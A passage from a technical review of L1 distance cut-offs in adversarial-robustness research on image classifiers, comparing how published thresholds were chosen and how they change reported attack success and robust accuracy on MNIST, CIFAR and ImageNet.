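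A percentage can also be ambiguous. Salamati and colleagues darkened whole colour channels of CIFAR pictures and reported an average perturbation of 17%. If they used the same formula, the L1 distance is about 522. If 17% is the average amount of darkening, the distance is about 261 for a picture of medium brightness. Both distances are far above 60, although darkening a channel leaves every outline in place.

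An L1 distance of 60 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 picture changes each value by 5/255 in colour but by 15/255 in greyscale, because a greyscale picture has only 1,024 values.

### The scale behind the cut-off of 60

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* does not state its pixel scale, but its examples almost rule out a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, an L1 distance of 1,000 would be an average change of a third of a step per value, or enough to turn 1.3 pixels from black to white. That is too small a change to call the picture completely destroyed.

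The figures cannot be means either. Rauber and colleagues explain that Foolbox averages the absolute changes and divides by the width of the pixel range, so the distance it reports can never exceed 1. The researchers must have computed a sum themselves. They probably did not average the three colours first, because the largest possible distance would then be 1,024, and an image could reach 1,000 only if nearly every value in it changed from one end of the range to the other.

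That leaves a sum over pixel values on a scale about 1 unit wide, or perhaps 2. The code suggests that the width is 1. The paper's CIFAR-10 network comes from an example for Keras, a library for building neural networks. Keras's published ResNet example for CIFAR-10, which appears to be the same one, divides all pixel values by 255 and then optionally subtracts the average image, which doesn't affect distances.

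The Tiny ImageNet network came from a different part of Keras and may have used another scale. According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.applications.resnet.preprocess_input*, the preparation step for the built-in ResNet models takes values from 0 to 255. An L1 threshold of 60 on that scale would have ruled out almost any change.

### Why 60 looked worse than the arithmetic suggests

An evenly spread change of 5/255 is faint. Yet the paper describes its example at the cut-off as only just recognisable as some kind of car or truck, and hard to make out without the original beside it. Salamati and colleagues, by contrast, describe a stop sign as merely fuzzy after an average change of 4%, or 10/255 per value.

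The choice of units cannot explain this. If pixel values ran from −1 to 1, an L1 distance of 60 would be only 30 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the change would be even fainter.

A more likely explanation is that the attack concentrated its changes. Foolbox offered two iterated attacks. One adds a multiple of the gradient, so values with large gradient entries change most. The other uses only the gradient's sign and changes values much more evenly. The paper calls its attack "Iterated Gradient Attack", which fits the first, but credits it to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, whose iterated method uses the sign.

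To make a truck hard to recognise, the changes have to be much more concentrated than ordinary unevenness would make them. If they followed a bell curve around zero with an average size of 5/255, only one value in a hundred would change by more than 16/255. If the whole change fell on an object covering a quarter of the picture, it would average 20/255 per value there, and if it fell on a tenth of the values, it would average 50/255. Such concentration is plausible because the defence forces the attacker to weaken the features of the original object.

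The picture itself may also have contributed. A dark or low-contrast thumbnail has little visible detail to lose, and a figure that enlarges each pixel can make speckle more obvious.

The paper does not give the L0, L2 or L-infinity distances of its examples, which would help to decide between these explanations. The L2 distance should have been easy to obtain, because Foolbox's default measure was the mean squared change, and L2 is the square root of 3,072 times that value. An L2 distance near 1.1 would mean that the attack had spread the change almost evenly, and one near 6 would mean that it had strongly concentrated the change.

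### Why a cut-off does not carry over to other image sizes

Tiny ImageNet pictures have four times as many values as CIFAR pictures, so the same change of 5/255 per value gives an L1 distance of 240. Had the researchers kept their cut-off of 60 for Tiny ImageNet, they would have allowed only a quarter as much change per value.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule that the threshold for an Lp distance must grow in proportion to d^(1/p), where d is the number of values in the image, to keep the average change per value constant. An L1 threshold must therefore grow in direct proportion to d, which makes it more sensitive to image size than an L2 or L-infinity threshold.

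The paper also justifies the rule by the ratio of the image's L2 length to the perturbation's, on the expectation that the eye is sensitive to this ratio. A CIFAR picture with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1 has an L2 length of 32. At an L1 distance of 60, this is about 30 times the length of a perturbation spread evenly over all values, but only 4 times the length of one that changes 60 values by 1 each. Scaling a threshold by image size therefore keeps the ratio constant only if the perturbation stays equally concentrated.

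Researchers do not always scale the threshold with the number of values in the image. Croce and Hein use thresholds of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the proportional threshold would be 588. A threshold of 60 allows an average change of 0.1/255 per value on ImageNet, compared with 5/255 on CIFAR-10.

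Experiments with image size show why scaling the threshold does not make results comparable either. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s to more than 50 times as many pixels, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier looked as strong as before. Their L1 distances must therefore have grown about as fast as the number of pixels, in line with the proportional rule.

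*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found a different pattern on image collections designed to isolate the effect of resolution. In one collection, the mean squared change in untargeted attacks fell from 0.000667 for 64×64 images to 0.0000432 for 400×400 images. The square root of this figure, which gives the typical change per value, fell to about a quarter. Because the number of values grew 39-fold, the L1 distance would still have risen about tenfold if the changes were equally concentrated at both sizes. The larger images would then have looked harder to attack under a fixed L1 cut-off, but easier under one scaled to the number of values.

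## How researchers choose an L1 cut-off

Scaling a cut-off to a new image size only helps if the original number was sound. There is no theory for choosing that number, and published L1 cut-offs for CIFAR pictures range from about 8 to 60. Researchers have chosen them by looking at damaged pictures, copying an earlier paper, or fixing the average change per pixel value. They could also base a cut-off on the performance of trained models, a limit in another norm, or the distances between classes.

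### Judging by eye

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* explains its cut-off of 60 in an appendix. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 pictures on their own non-negative network and compared each result with its original at increasing L1 distances. The appendix shows six pairs, from the truck at 10 to the destroyed picture at 1,000. The researchers then looked for the distance beyond which they could no longer be confident that the label was correct.

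The researchers hold that an attack should leave no perceptible difference, because then nobody can dispute what the picture shows, though they acknowledge that not everyone in the field agrees. By this principle, the L1 cut-off should be below 60, since they describe the difference at 60 as already obvious. They chose 60, where the original class was only just recognisable, to give large attacks some leeway. For the picture at 1,000, they argue instead that it no longer resembles anything in the CIFAR collection.

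Even by the more lenient standard, an L1 cut-off of 60 may be too high. CIFAR-10 has separate classes for automobiles and trucks, so a viewer who can't tell which of the two an image shows, as in the researchers' own example, can no longer identify its class.

They used the L1 distance "simply because it has been used by prior works", and they say that it is not an ideal measure of visual difference.

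The procedure is quick and at least involves looking at the pictures, but it rests on little evidence. The people who built the defence viewed "several images", and all six published examples come from one attack on one network. A different attack could have led the same viewers to a different number because, as the previous section showed, an L1 distance of 60 is faint when an attack spreads it evenly. The researchers also had a conflict of interest, since every image beyond the cut-off counts as a failed attack and improves the defence's score. They seem to have chosen against their own interest, however, because a lower cut-off would have made the defence look even better.

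A cut-off of 60 is harder to justify on MNIST. The paper's formal definition describes the maximum distance as "problem-dependent", yet the researchers used the same number for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The appendix's discussion and examples cover only CIFAR. Keeping the average change per value the same would have given a cut-off of about 15 on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 with a distance of at most 20, so a cut-off of 60 allows digits whose class has changed. Any change that used the full 20 would have been excluded by a cut-off of 15.

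### When a change becomes visible

A stricter way to judge by eye is to ask when people start to notice the change at all. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tried this on ImageNet photographs in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They generated adversarial perturbations with the minimum-distance method of Szegedy and co-authors and with the fast gradient sign method, scaled them to different strengths, and inspected a few hundred of the resulting images.

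For Szegedy's attack, the change was slightly visible in almost all images once the L1 distance per pixel exceeded 15. The corresponding L-infinity threshold was 100. For the sign method, both thresholds were about 15. The L-infinity thresholds differ because Szegedy's attack concentrates its changes on the object, while the sign method changes the whole picture evenly.

A largest change of 100 is possible only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The two distances are equal for an evenly spread perturbation, so "per pixel" must mean an average over individual colour values. Adding up the three colours would have made the L1 figure three times as large. The visibility threshold is therefore an average change of about 15/255 per colour value.

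An average change of 15/255 on a CIFAR picture is an L1 distance of 181, three times the cut-off of 60. Luo and colleagues found a change of this average strength only slightly visible, yet a third of it made a CIFAR truck hard to recognise. This is probably partly because their photographs were larger, so an object covered many more pixels and could stay recognisable under more speckle. The attack on the truck may also have concentrated its changes much more. Researchers choosing a cut-off should consider visibility first.

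The figure of 15 is also a poor guide to which changes are imperceptible. The change was visible in almost every image at that strength, and in many it must have become visible at a lower one. Luo and colleagues call the figure a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network.

### Taking over an earlier number

Most work on robustness to L1 attacks uses much smaller limits. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied whether one model could resist several kinds of attack at once, which required a limit for each kind. They set the L1 limit at 10 on MNIST and 2000/255 (about 7.8) on CIFAR-10. They also used an L2 limit of 2 on MNIST and L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

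Neither the description of the experiments nor the appendix on training includes a reason for the L1 limits. The CIFAR limit, 2000/255, suggests that somebody picked 2,000 as a round number on the scale from 0 to 255. It is enough to turn two pixels from black to white and a third pixel most of the way. The MNIST limit of 10 is enough to erase about a tenth of the ink in an average digit.

The CIFAR-10 limit then rose by half. Croce and Hein set theirs at 12 in 2021, describing it as similar to the one that Maini and colleagues had used in 2020, and by then they could call 12 a common choice. They also tested some models at 8 and 16, and used 12 on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet. They don't explain any of these numbers. Five years later, Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, still used 12 on CIFAR and 60 on ImageNet when they ran conventional L1 attacks for comparison. (The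 ImageNet limit of 60 has nothing to do with the cut-off of 60 in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*.)

The closest thing to a justification is a general remark by Croce and Hein that L1 attacks change few values and leave most of the image as it was, so the classifier's decision should not change either. This is plausible for a photograph at a distance of 12. The most effective single step changes about 25 of the 3,072 values, and the whole distance is enough to turn only four pixels from black to white. But the argument doesn't hold for every kind of picture. The 20 altered pixels that turned a 3 into a 5 made up less than 3% of the image.

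Researchers have a good reason to reuse an existing cut-off even if nobody has justified it. Robust accuracies are comparable only at the same distance, so a researcher who picks a better cut-off can't compare the new results with any earlier ones. Croce and Hein could rank twelve models from different groups because they tested them all at a cut-off of 12. But reusing numbers can also spread mistakes, as with the published result that was labelled 2000/255 but was really for 12.

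A model trained against a fixed cut-off can also adapt to that particular number. Tramèr and Boneh inspected the first layer of an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Apart from filters with very small weights, the layer had three filters, which respond only when a pixel value exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so a change of up to 0.3 cannot push them across either threshold. An L1 attack can change a single pixel by much more, and at an L1 distance of 10 the network's accuracy was only 12.1%, about the same as an undefended network's.

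In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure, which they call "epsilon overfitting", in models trained quickly with a single attack step of fixed size. One model trained at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 classified images well after a single-step attack of size 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. Testing only at the distance a field has agreed on would miss this failure, which is a reason to report results at several distances.

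### Calibrating against trained models

Researchers could set the cut-off by what the best available defences can withstand, rather than reuse an existing number. They would train models against attacks at a range of distances, measure each model's accuracy under a strong attack, and choose a distance at which the best model keeps some agreed share of its accuracy. Researchers learn little about which defence is better if the cut-off is so small that every reasonable model passes or so large that every model fails.

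If the rule were that the best model should still classify half the images correctly, Croce and Hein's results would put the cut-off for CIFAR-10 at about 16. Their most robust model, trained against L1 attacks at a distance of 12, classified 87.1% of clean images correctly. Under their full set of attacks, it classified 70.6% correctly at a distance of 8 and 60.3% at 12. Under a quicker version of the attack, it classified 61.3% correctly at 12 and 50.6% at 16.

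The same results suggest that 60 is far too large for this purpose. Between distances of 8 and 12, the model loses about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy per unit of distance. At that rate, its accuracy would reach zero at about 35. The decline need not be linear, and a model trained for larger distances would do better at them, but models would probably have little accuracy left to compare at 60.

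Calibration of this kind also gives some indirect evidence about the images. If a model still classifies 60% of them correctly after a strong attack, those attacked images must still contain information about their original class. People might not be able to recognise that class, however, because the model might rely on patterns that people don't notice, or might still classify a digit as a 3 after the attack has turned it into a 5.

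The larger problem is that the cut-off would change whenever training methods improved. Maini and colleagues reported that ordinary adversarial training against L1 attacks produced a CIFAR-10 model with less than 8% accuracy at a distance of 12. Croce and Hein then replaced the training attack with one that varied how many values it changed, and reached 60.3%. The rule would therefore have produced a much smaller cut-off in 2020 than in 2021, although the pictures and the people looking at them were the same.

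### Matching a limit in another norm

Researchers can derive an L1 limit for CIFAR-10 from either of two well-established limits, 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. There are two natural ways to do this. They can choose the smallest L1 limit that allows every perturbation the original limit allows, or the largest L1 limit that allows only those perturbations.

| Established limit on CIFAR-10 | Smallest L1 limit that admits every permitted change | Largest L1 limit that admits no others |
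|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 8/255 | 96 | 0.03 |
| L-infinity of 4/255 | 48 | 0.016 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 |

The range is far too wide to justify a particular L1 cut-off. The customary 12 falls inside it for all three limits, but so would almost any other plausible number. In practice, an L1 limit of 12 allows a very different kind of change from an L2 limit of 0.5. A perturbation that reaches both limits has to change at least 576 values, whereas the most effective L1 step changes about 25.

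Researchers could also match the difficulty of the attacks. For example, they could train one model against L-infinity attacks and another against L1 attacks, then adjust the L1 limit until each model was equally accurate against its own type of attack. Tramèr and Boneh's limits give fairly close accuracies on CIFAR-10, at 71.0% for L-infinity and 66.2% for L1. The match is worse on MNIST, where accuracy was 91.1% for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2. Tramèr and Boneh don't say they were aiming for equal difficulty.

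How hard an attack limit is to withstand depends on the model. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks fell to 16.4% under L1 attacks. A model trained against L1 attacks kept 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks. The L1 limit is therefore much harder than the L-infinity limit for the first model but easier for the second, so no single conversion between the two limits suits both models.

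Tramèr and Boneh also prove that no classifier for the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues can average more than 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, over two attacks with very different L1 sizes. An L1 change of 2 is enough to reverse the one strong feature, whereas the L-infinity attack that reverses all the weak ones adds up to about 333 in the earlier example.

Tramèr and Boneh tested an attack that mixes two kinds of perturbation and could use, for instance, half the L-infinity limit of 4/255 and half the L1 limit of 7.8. On CIFAR-10, one model's accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one kind and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. A half-and-half mixture can have an L1 distance of up to 28, more than three times the L1 limit, so whether it counts as a success depends on which limit the evaluator applies.

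### Using the distances between classes

Researchers can also derive a cut-off from the data by finding the closest pair of images from different classes and taking half the distance between them. If the cut-off is any larger, some image may be within the cut-off distance of both originals. A classifier would then have to give that image two different labels to be robust on both, which is impossible.

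On MNIST, this would mean a cut-off of no more than 10, because the 3 and the 5 in Tramèr and colleagues' altered-digit example are at most 20 apart. Tramèr and Boneh used the same limit, though they do not give this reason for it. However, the 5 was made by hand and is not part of the dataset. A search through the original digits alone might have found no pair so close and allowed a larger cut-off.

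A general weakness of this method is that the result depends on which images the dataset contains. Adding images can reduce the distance between the closest pair but never increase it, and a single mislabelled duplicate would reduce it to zero. To avoid this, researchers would have to remove doubtful images or ignore the closest few pairs, and either step would again require them to judge by eye.

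The method also only prevents a picture from changing from one class to another, and a picture can become unrecognisable long before it looks like something else. Two unrelated CIFAR pictures with evenly distributed values are about 1,024 apart. Half of that is 512, which is more than the distance of 400 at which the original object had disappeared in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. The closest pair in the dataset would give a smaller cut-off, but it might still be too large to keep every picture recognisable. Half the distance between classes is therefore an upper limit on a sensible cut-off, and the right value may be far lower.

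### Fixing the average change

Shirian and Vadaei set a limit on the average change per value and let the total follow from the image size. Their attack has to meet three conditions:

- The average absolute change over all values is at most 4/255.
- No value changes by more than a local limit, which varies from pixel to pixel around 12/255.
- All values stay between 0 and 1.

The local limits are drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2/255, truncated to run from about 6/255 to 18/255. The three colours of a pixel share one limit. The total L1 distance is 4/255 times the number of colour values in the picture, or about 48 on CIFAR and 2,361 on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

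Shirian and Vadaei use an average so that the stated limit doesn't depend on the number of values in the image. This solves the scaling problem described in the previous section and makes the units clear. They don't explain why they chose an average of 4/255 or local limits of about 12/255. An average limit of 4/255 admits every perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 4/255, which Tramèr and Boneh used on CIFAR-10, but Shirian and Vadaei don't mention a connection.

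The local limits make the total of 48 a very different restriction from the cut-off of 60, although the two numbers are close. If every local limit were exactly 12/255, an attacker could reach the full 48 only by changing at least a third of the values in the picture, and could not turn even one pixel from black to white. The limits therefore rule out the kind of concentrated damage that may have ruined the truck at 60.

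For the same reason, a larger total does not necessarily make the attack stronger. Shirian and Vadaei ran Croce and Hein's attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model. With a conventional L1 limit of 12, it fooled the model on 84.0% of the images the model had originally classified correctly. With the total of 48 and the local limits, an adapted version succeeded on 32.6%. On ImageNet, the larger total gave the higher success rate, 69.0% at the average of 4/255 compared with 44.5% at the conventional limit of 60. The total there was 39 times as large, which evidently outweighed the local limits. Shirian and Vadaei point out that the two settings differ in both the total and the local limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

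A fixed average also does not determine how a picture looks. Their own attack concentrates its changes on the parts of the image the model is most sensitive to. On CIFAR-10 it used slightly less of the permitted total than three standard attacks under the same limits, but its images were less similar to the originals on SSIM, a computed measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. They scored 0.955, compared with 0.980 to 0.982 for the other attacks. The differences are small and no human viewers took part, but a lower score is what one would expect when an attack concentrates its changes.

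### Published limits on one scale

The table converts each published limit to a total change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and to an average change per value, in steps of 1/255. The ImageNet conversions assume pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The entry for Luo and colleagues is an estimate of when a change becomes visible, which they did not use as a cut-off.

On CIFAR, the largest L1 limit is almost eight times the smallest. Across all three kinds of image, the average change per value varies by a factor of nearly 200, and the largest and smallest averages both come from an L1 limit of 60.

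| Source | Images | Limit as published | Sum, 0 to 1 scale | Average change per value, in 255ths | Reason given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* | MNIST | 60 | 60 | 19.5 | Judged by eye, on CIFAR pictures |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | None |
| *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 60 | 60 | 5.0 | Judged by eye |
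| Shirian and Vadaei | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Average of 4/255, with local limits | 48 | 4.0 | Average chosen to suit any image size; none for 4/255 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 16 | 1.3 | None |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | Similar to earlier work on CIFAR-10 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 | 0.7 | None |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 2000/255 | 7.8 | 0.65 | None |
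| Luo and colleagues | ImageNet | 15 per pixel | 8,855 | 15 | Visible by eye in almost all images |
| Shirian and Vadaei | ImageNet | Average of 4/255, with local limits | 2,361 | 4.0 | As for CIFAR |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | 60 | 60 | 0.1 | None |

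## How the cut-off changes the reported success of an attack

Published L1 cut-offs differ so widely that the same attack on the same classifier can have very different success rates in different papers.

### The scoring rule

Let dₓ be the distance between a test image x and the misclassified version that the attack returns. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, the success rate at a cut-off ε is the average, over all N test images, of an indicator that is 1 when dₓ is within the cut-off and 0 otherwise:

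success(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 1[dₓ ≤ ε]

An image's distance counts as infinite if the attack finds no error for it, and as zero if the classifier already mislabels the original. Robust accuracy at ε is 1 − success(ε).

Suppose an attack on ten CIFAR pictures returns errors at L1 distances of 5, 9, 14, 30, 55, 58, 70, 120, 400 and 1,000. The published limits would give these results:

| L1 cut-off | Images within it | Success rate |
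|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 1 | 10% |
| 12 | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | 3 | 30% |
| 48 | 4 | 40% |
| 60 | 6 | 60% |
| None | 10 | 100% |

Two of the six successes at a cut-off of 60 have distances of 55 and 58. Nobody can set the cut-off by eye to within a tenth, and lowering it by that much, to 54, would reduce the success rate from 60% to 40%.

Papers on minimum-distance attacks often report the mean or median distance instead. Here the median is 56.5 and the mean is 176. The two ruined pictures, at 400 and 1,000, contribute 140 of that 176.

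Papers also calculate the success rate over different sets of images. Croce and Hein count every test image, while some papers count only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Croce and Hein's own model has 87.1% accuracy on clean images and 60.3% under attack, so the attack's success rate is 39.7% over all images and 30.8% over those the model labelled correctly before the attack.

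### Rejecting distant images or searching inside the limit

An evaluator can either run the attack with no distance limit and then count every result beyond the cut-off as a failure, or restrict the search to images within the cut-off. A perfect search would give the same success rate either way, because an image has an adversarial example within the cut-off exactly when its nearest adversarial example is within the cut-off.

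Real searches miss nearby errors and return more distant ones. Suppose the last four pictures in the example, returned at 70, 120, 400 and 1,000, also had errors at 20, 35, 45 and 50 that the attack missed. Rejecting results beyond 60 would still give a success rate of 60% and count four attacks as resisted, although the true figure would be 100%. A search constrained to the cut-off can also miss errors, but it doesn't spend steps on images too distant to count.

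Attacks can overshoot by a large factor. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced an attack that succeeded on nearly every image with L1 changes up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier attacks. If an image can be misclassified at a distance of 12, an attack that overshoots by a factor of ten reports a distance of 120.

Croce and Hein tested ZO-ADMM, an attack that minimises the L1 distance without using gradients. It usually found a misclassified image but could not bring it within an L1 distance of 12 from the original in the 5,000 queries it was allowed. At that cut-off, it left one of Maini and colleagues' models with 81.3% accuracy, close to the 84.6% on clean images. Another attack, which kept its changes within the limit and used the same number of queries, reduced the accuracy to 68.4%, and Croce and Hein's full set of attacks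 reduced it to 46.8%.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much less often an attack succeeds when a limit is enforced only after it has run. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with a total L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 16/255 on the change to any single value. In one version, they ran the attack without the cap, trimmed the larger changes to 16/255, and tested the image again. In the other, they enforced the cap at every step.

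| Attack | Success when trimmed afterwards | Success when capped throughout |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 (Croce and Hein's attack) | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN-L1 (a minimum-distance attack) | 3.83% | 91.94% |

The minimum-distance attack's success rate probably fell more because the attack stops just past the class boundary, where almost any trimming moves the image back across. The cap applies to single values, so these percentages do not carry over to an L1 cut-off. But rejecting an image is harsher than trimming it, since a trimmed image is tested again and may still count as a success.

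An attack may search beyond the distance limit as long as its final image is within it. Croce and Hein's attack spends the first 30% of its steps within three times the limit, the next 30% within twice the limit, and the last 40% within the limit. With a limit of 12, it looks for promising regions up to a distance of 36, then brings the image back within 12 and refines it.

### What the cut-off hides in the non-negative networks' results

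*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* uses rejection on MNIST and CIFAR, with its cut-off of 60, and plots the success rate against the confidence required in the target class. The iterated attack's success against the non-negative networks falls to 0% by a required confidence of 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 2% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

Those confidences are low even allowing for the number of classes. If the probability were split equally, each class would get 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, so the attack could raise the target class's probability to only a few times that level.

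A success rate of 0% can mean that no image reaches the required confidence, that the images that do are beyond the cut-off, or that the search missed them. The first is hardly possible on CIFAR-10, where the non-negative network's average confidence on ordinary test images was 93.8%. With no distance limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a photograph of a truck that the network confidently recognises. The cut-off, the search, or both must therefore explain the zero. The researchers say that attacks on CIFAR often produced large changes, so the cut-off must account for some of the failures. A curve without the cut-off would show how many, but they don't give one.

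The iterated attack's low success rate on Tiny ImageNet suggests that its search failed to find images that would have worked. The attack probably had no distance limit there, yet it succeeded on only 17% of images even at a required confidence of 0.5%. The network must give the correct class more than 2% confidence on many ordinary photographs, so substituting one of them would have worked where the attack failed.

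The researchers also suggest using confidence to detect attacks. If the CIFAR-10 network gave no answer whenever its confidence was 40% or less, it would lose only 1.2% accuracy. They suggest this only if the iterated attack is the sole threat, but the cut-off matters even then. Their scoring counts a ruined picture at a distance of 400 as a failed attack even if the network classifies it as a truck with 90% confidence, which is high enough to pass the confidence filter.

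To check whether the defence merely hid its gradients, the researchers ran the transfer test described earlier, in which 1.042% of the images made for the unconstrained network fooled the constrained one. Their source network was a sound choice, since Carlini and colleagues recommend an undefended model as similar to the defended one as possible. Carlini and colleagues also recommend images that the source network misclassifies with high confidence, but *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* gives neither the confidence nor the distances of its transferred images. Errors on an ordinary network usually lie very close to the original image, so the transferred changes may have been tiny. The test shows that the constrained network does not share most of the other network's errors, but not that it has few errors of its own within a distance of 60. The researchers also found no benefit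 against untargeted attacks, even when the attack took a single step.

### Why evaluators also run attacks with no limit

With no limit on distance, every attack should eventually succeed on every image, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats a success rate below 100% as a sign that the attack is working badly, often because the defence deprives it of useful gradients. Carlini and colleagues also advise evaluators to check for this.

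The uniform grey image mentioned earlier lies within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 of every picture, so an attack can replace any picture with it. The classifier gives the grey image the same label whatever the original showed, and that label is correct for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed 10%. A paper that reports higher accuracy at that distance used a faulty attack.

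The same reasoning gives a limit for L1. Turning a CIFAR picture grey takes an L1 distance of at most 3,072 × 0.5 = 1,536. On MNIST, erasing the digit takes a smaller distance than turning the picture grey, and the average is about 102. If an MNIST classifier seems to keep high accuracy at an L1 distance well above 102, the attack used to test it was too weak.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences used operations with no meaningful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the distance limits set in each defence's paper.

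One attack method targets defences that clean the image before classifying it. Suppose the cleaning step g has no usable gradient but changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the whole defence to get its output, then computes the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still accurate enough to find misclassified images over many steps.

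Croce and Hein found a clear case under L1. A model from Xiao and colleagues classified 79.4% of clean images correctly, and three gradient-based attacks with a limit of 12 reduced this accuracy only to between 72.6% and 78.9%. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.2%. An attack that uses less information about the network should not do better, so this result is another of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Others are a single-step attack that beats an iterated one, random sampling that finds errors the gradient attack missed, and a success rate that does not rise with the permitted distance.

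An evaluator can run an attack without a distance limit and still discard ruined images afterwards. The unlimited run shows whether the attack can find an error at all, even if that error is a grey smear that the classifier labels a truck. The cut-off then determines whether the error counts against the classifier. Carlini and colleagues explicitly allow evaluators to count distant images as failed attacks, provided they state the threshold. In the ten-picture example, the evaluator would report a success rate of 100% with no limit and 60% at a cut-off of 60.

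A 100% success rate is only a minimum requirement, because an attack can find an error for every image and still return errors much farther from the original images than necessary, as EAD did on one MNIST model.

### L1 results under stronger attacks

Croce and Hein combined their L1 attack with FAB and Square Attack to form L1-AutoAttack, and tested published CIFAR-10 models at a distance of 12. Two of the models came from Maini and colleagues, and one each from Madaan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang.

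| Model | Reported robust accuracy | Under L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.18% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 7.6% |

Croce and Hein tested 1,000 images, so each new figure has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. The drop for Madaan and colleagues' model is about that size, while the other four drops are much larger. Croce and Hein had to retrain Kim and colleagues' model from its published code because the original was unavailable, so the comparison for that model is less exact.

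Xu and Yang's model appeared more robust than both of Maini and colleagues' models, but under the stronger attacks its accuracy falls to less than a fifth of theirs. No cut-off could have corrected the earlier ranking, because the earlier evaluations had missed errors inside the limit.

Recent models that resist several kinds of attack have L1 results close to those of Croce and Hein's 2021 model. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that reduces correlations between the network's weights. At an L1 distance of 12, its CIFAR-10 model classifies 59.9% of images correctly, compared with 55.4% to 59.1% for three earlier methods. The model's accuracy is 73.6% at an L-infinity distance of 2/255 and 65.3% at an L2 distance of 0.5.

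When Jin and colleagues raise the L-infinity limit to 8/255 and the L2 limit to 1.5, their model's accuracy is 43.4% under L-infinity attacks, 37.6% under L2 attacks and 52.6% under L1 attacks. The L1 limit is 12 in both comparisons, but L1 attacks are the most damaging of the three when the other two limits are lower and the least damaging when they are raised.

Ordinary models remain very easy to fool well below the cut-off of 60. At an L1 distance of 4, Shirian and colleagues found that L1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model had labelled correctly. At the same distance, a single run of Croce and Hein's attack succeeded on 8.65% of such images for their L1-trained model, so the gap between the two models is already large at a fifteenth of the cut-off.

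### Why a full curve is better than one number

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing single-threshold scores with a curve over all distances. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) then checked 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one threshold, and five more at only a few.

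Results at a single threshold can be misleading because the curves of two classifiers can cross. Risse and colleagues compared four defences on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks. The table gives the share of images misclassified, so a lower value means a better defence.

| Training method | At 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
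| Wide margins with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins for L1 and L-infinity together | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Croce and Hein's L1 results contain a similar reversal. At a distance of 8, Kim and colleagues' model has an accuracy of 30.1%, compared with 22.4% for Xiao and colleagues' model, but at 12 the accuracies are 15.1% and 16.9%. The difference at 12 is small enough to be due to chance, but Kim and colleagues' model has clearly lost the lead it had at 8.

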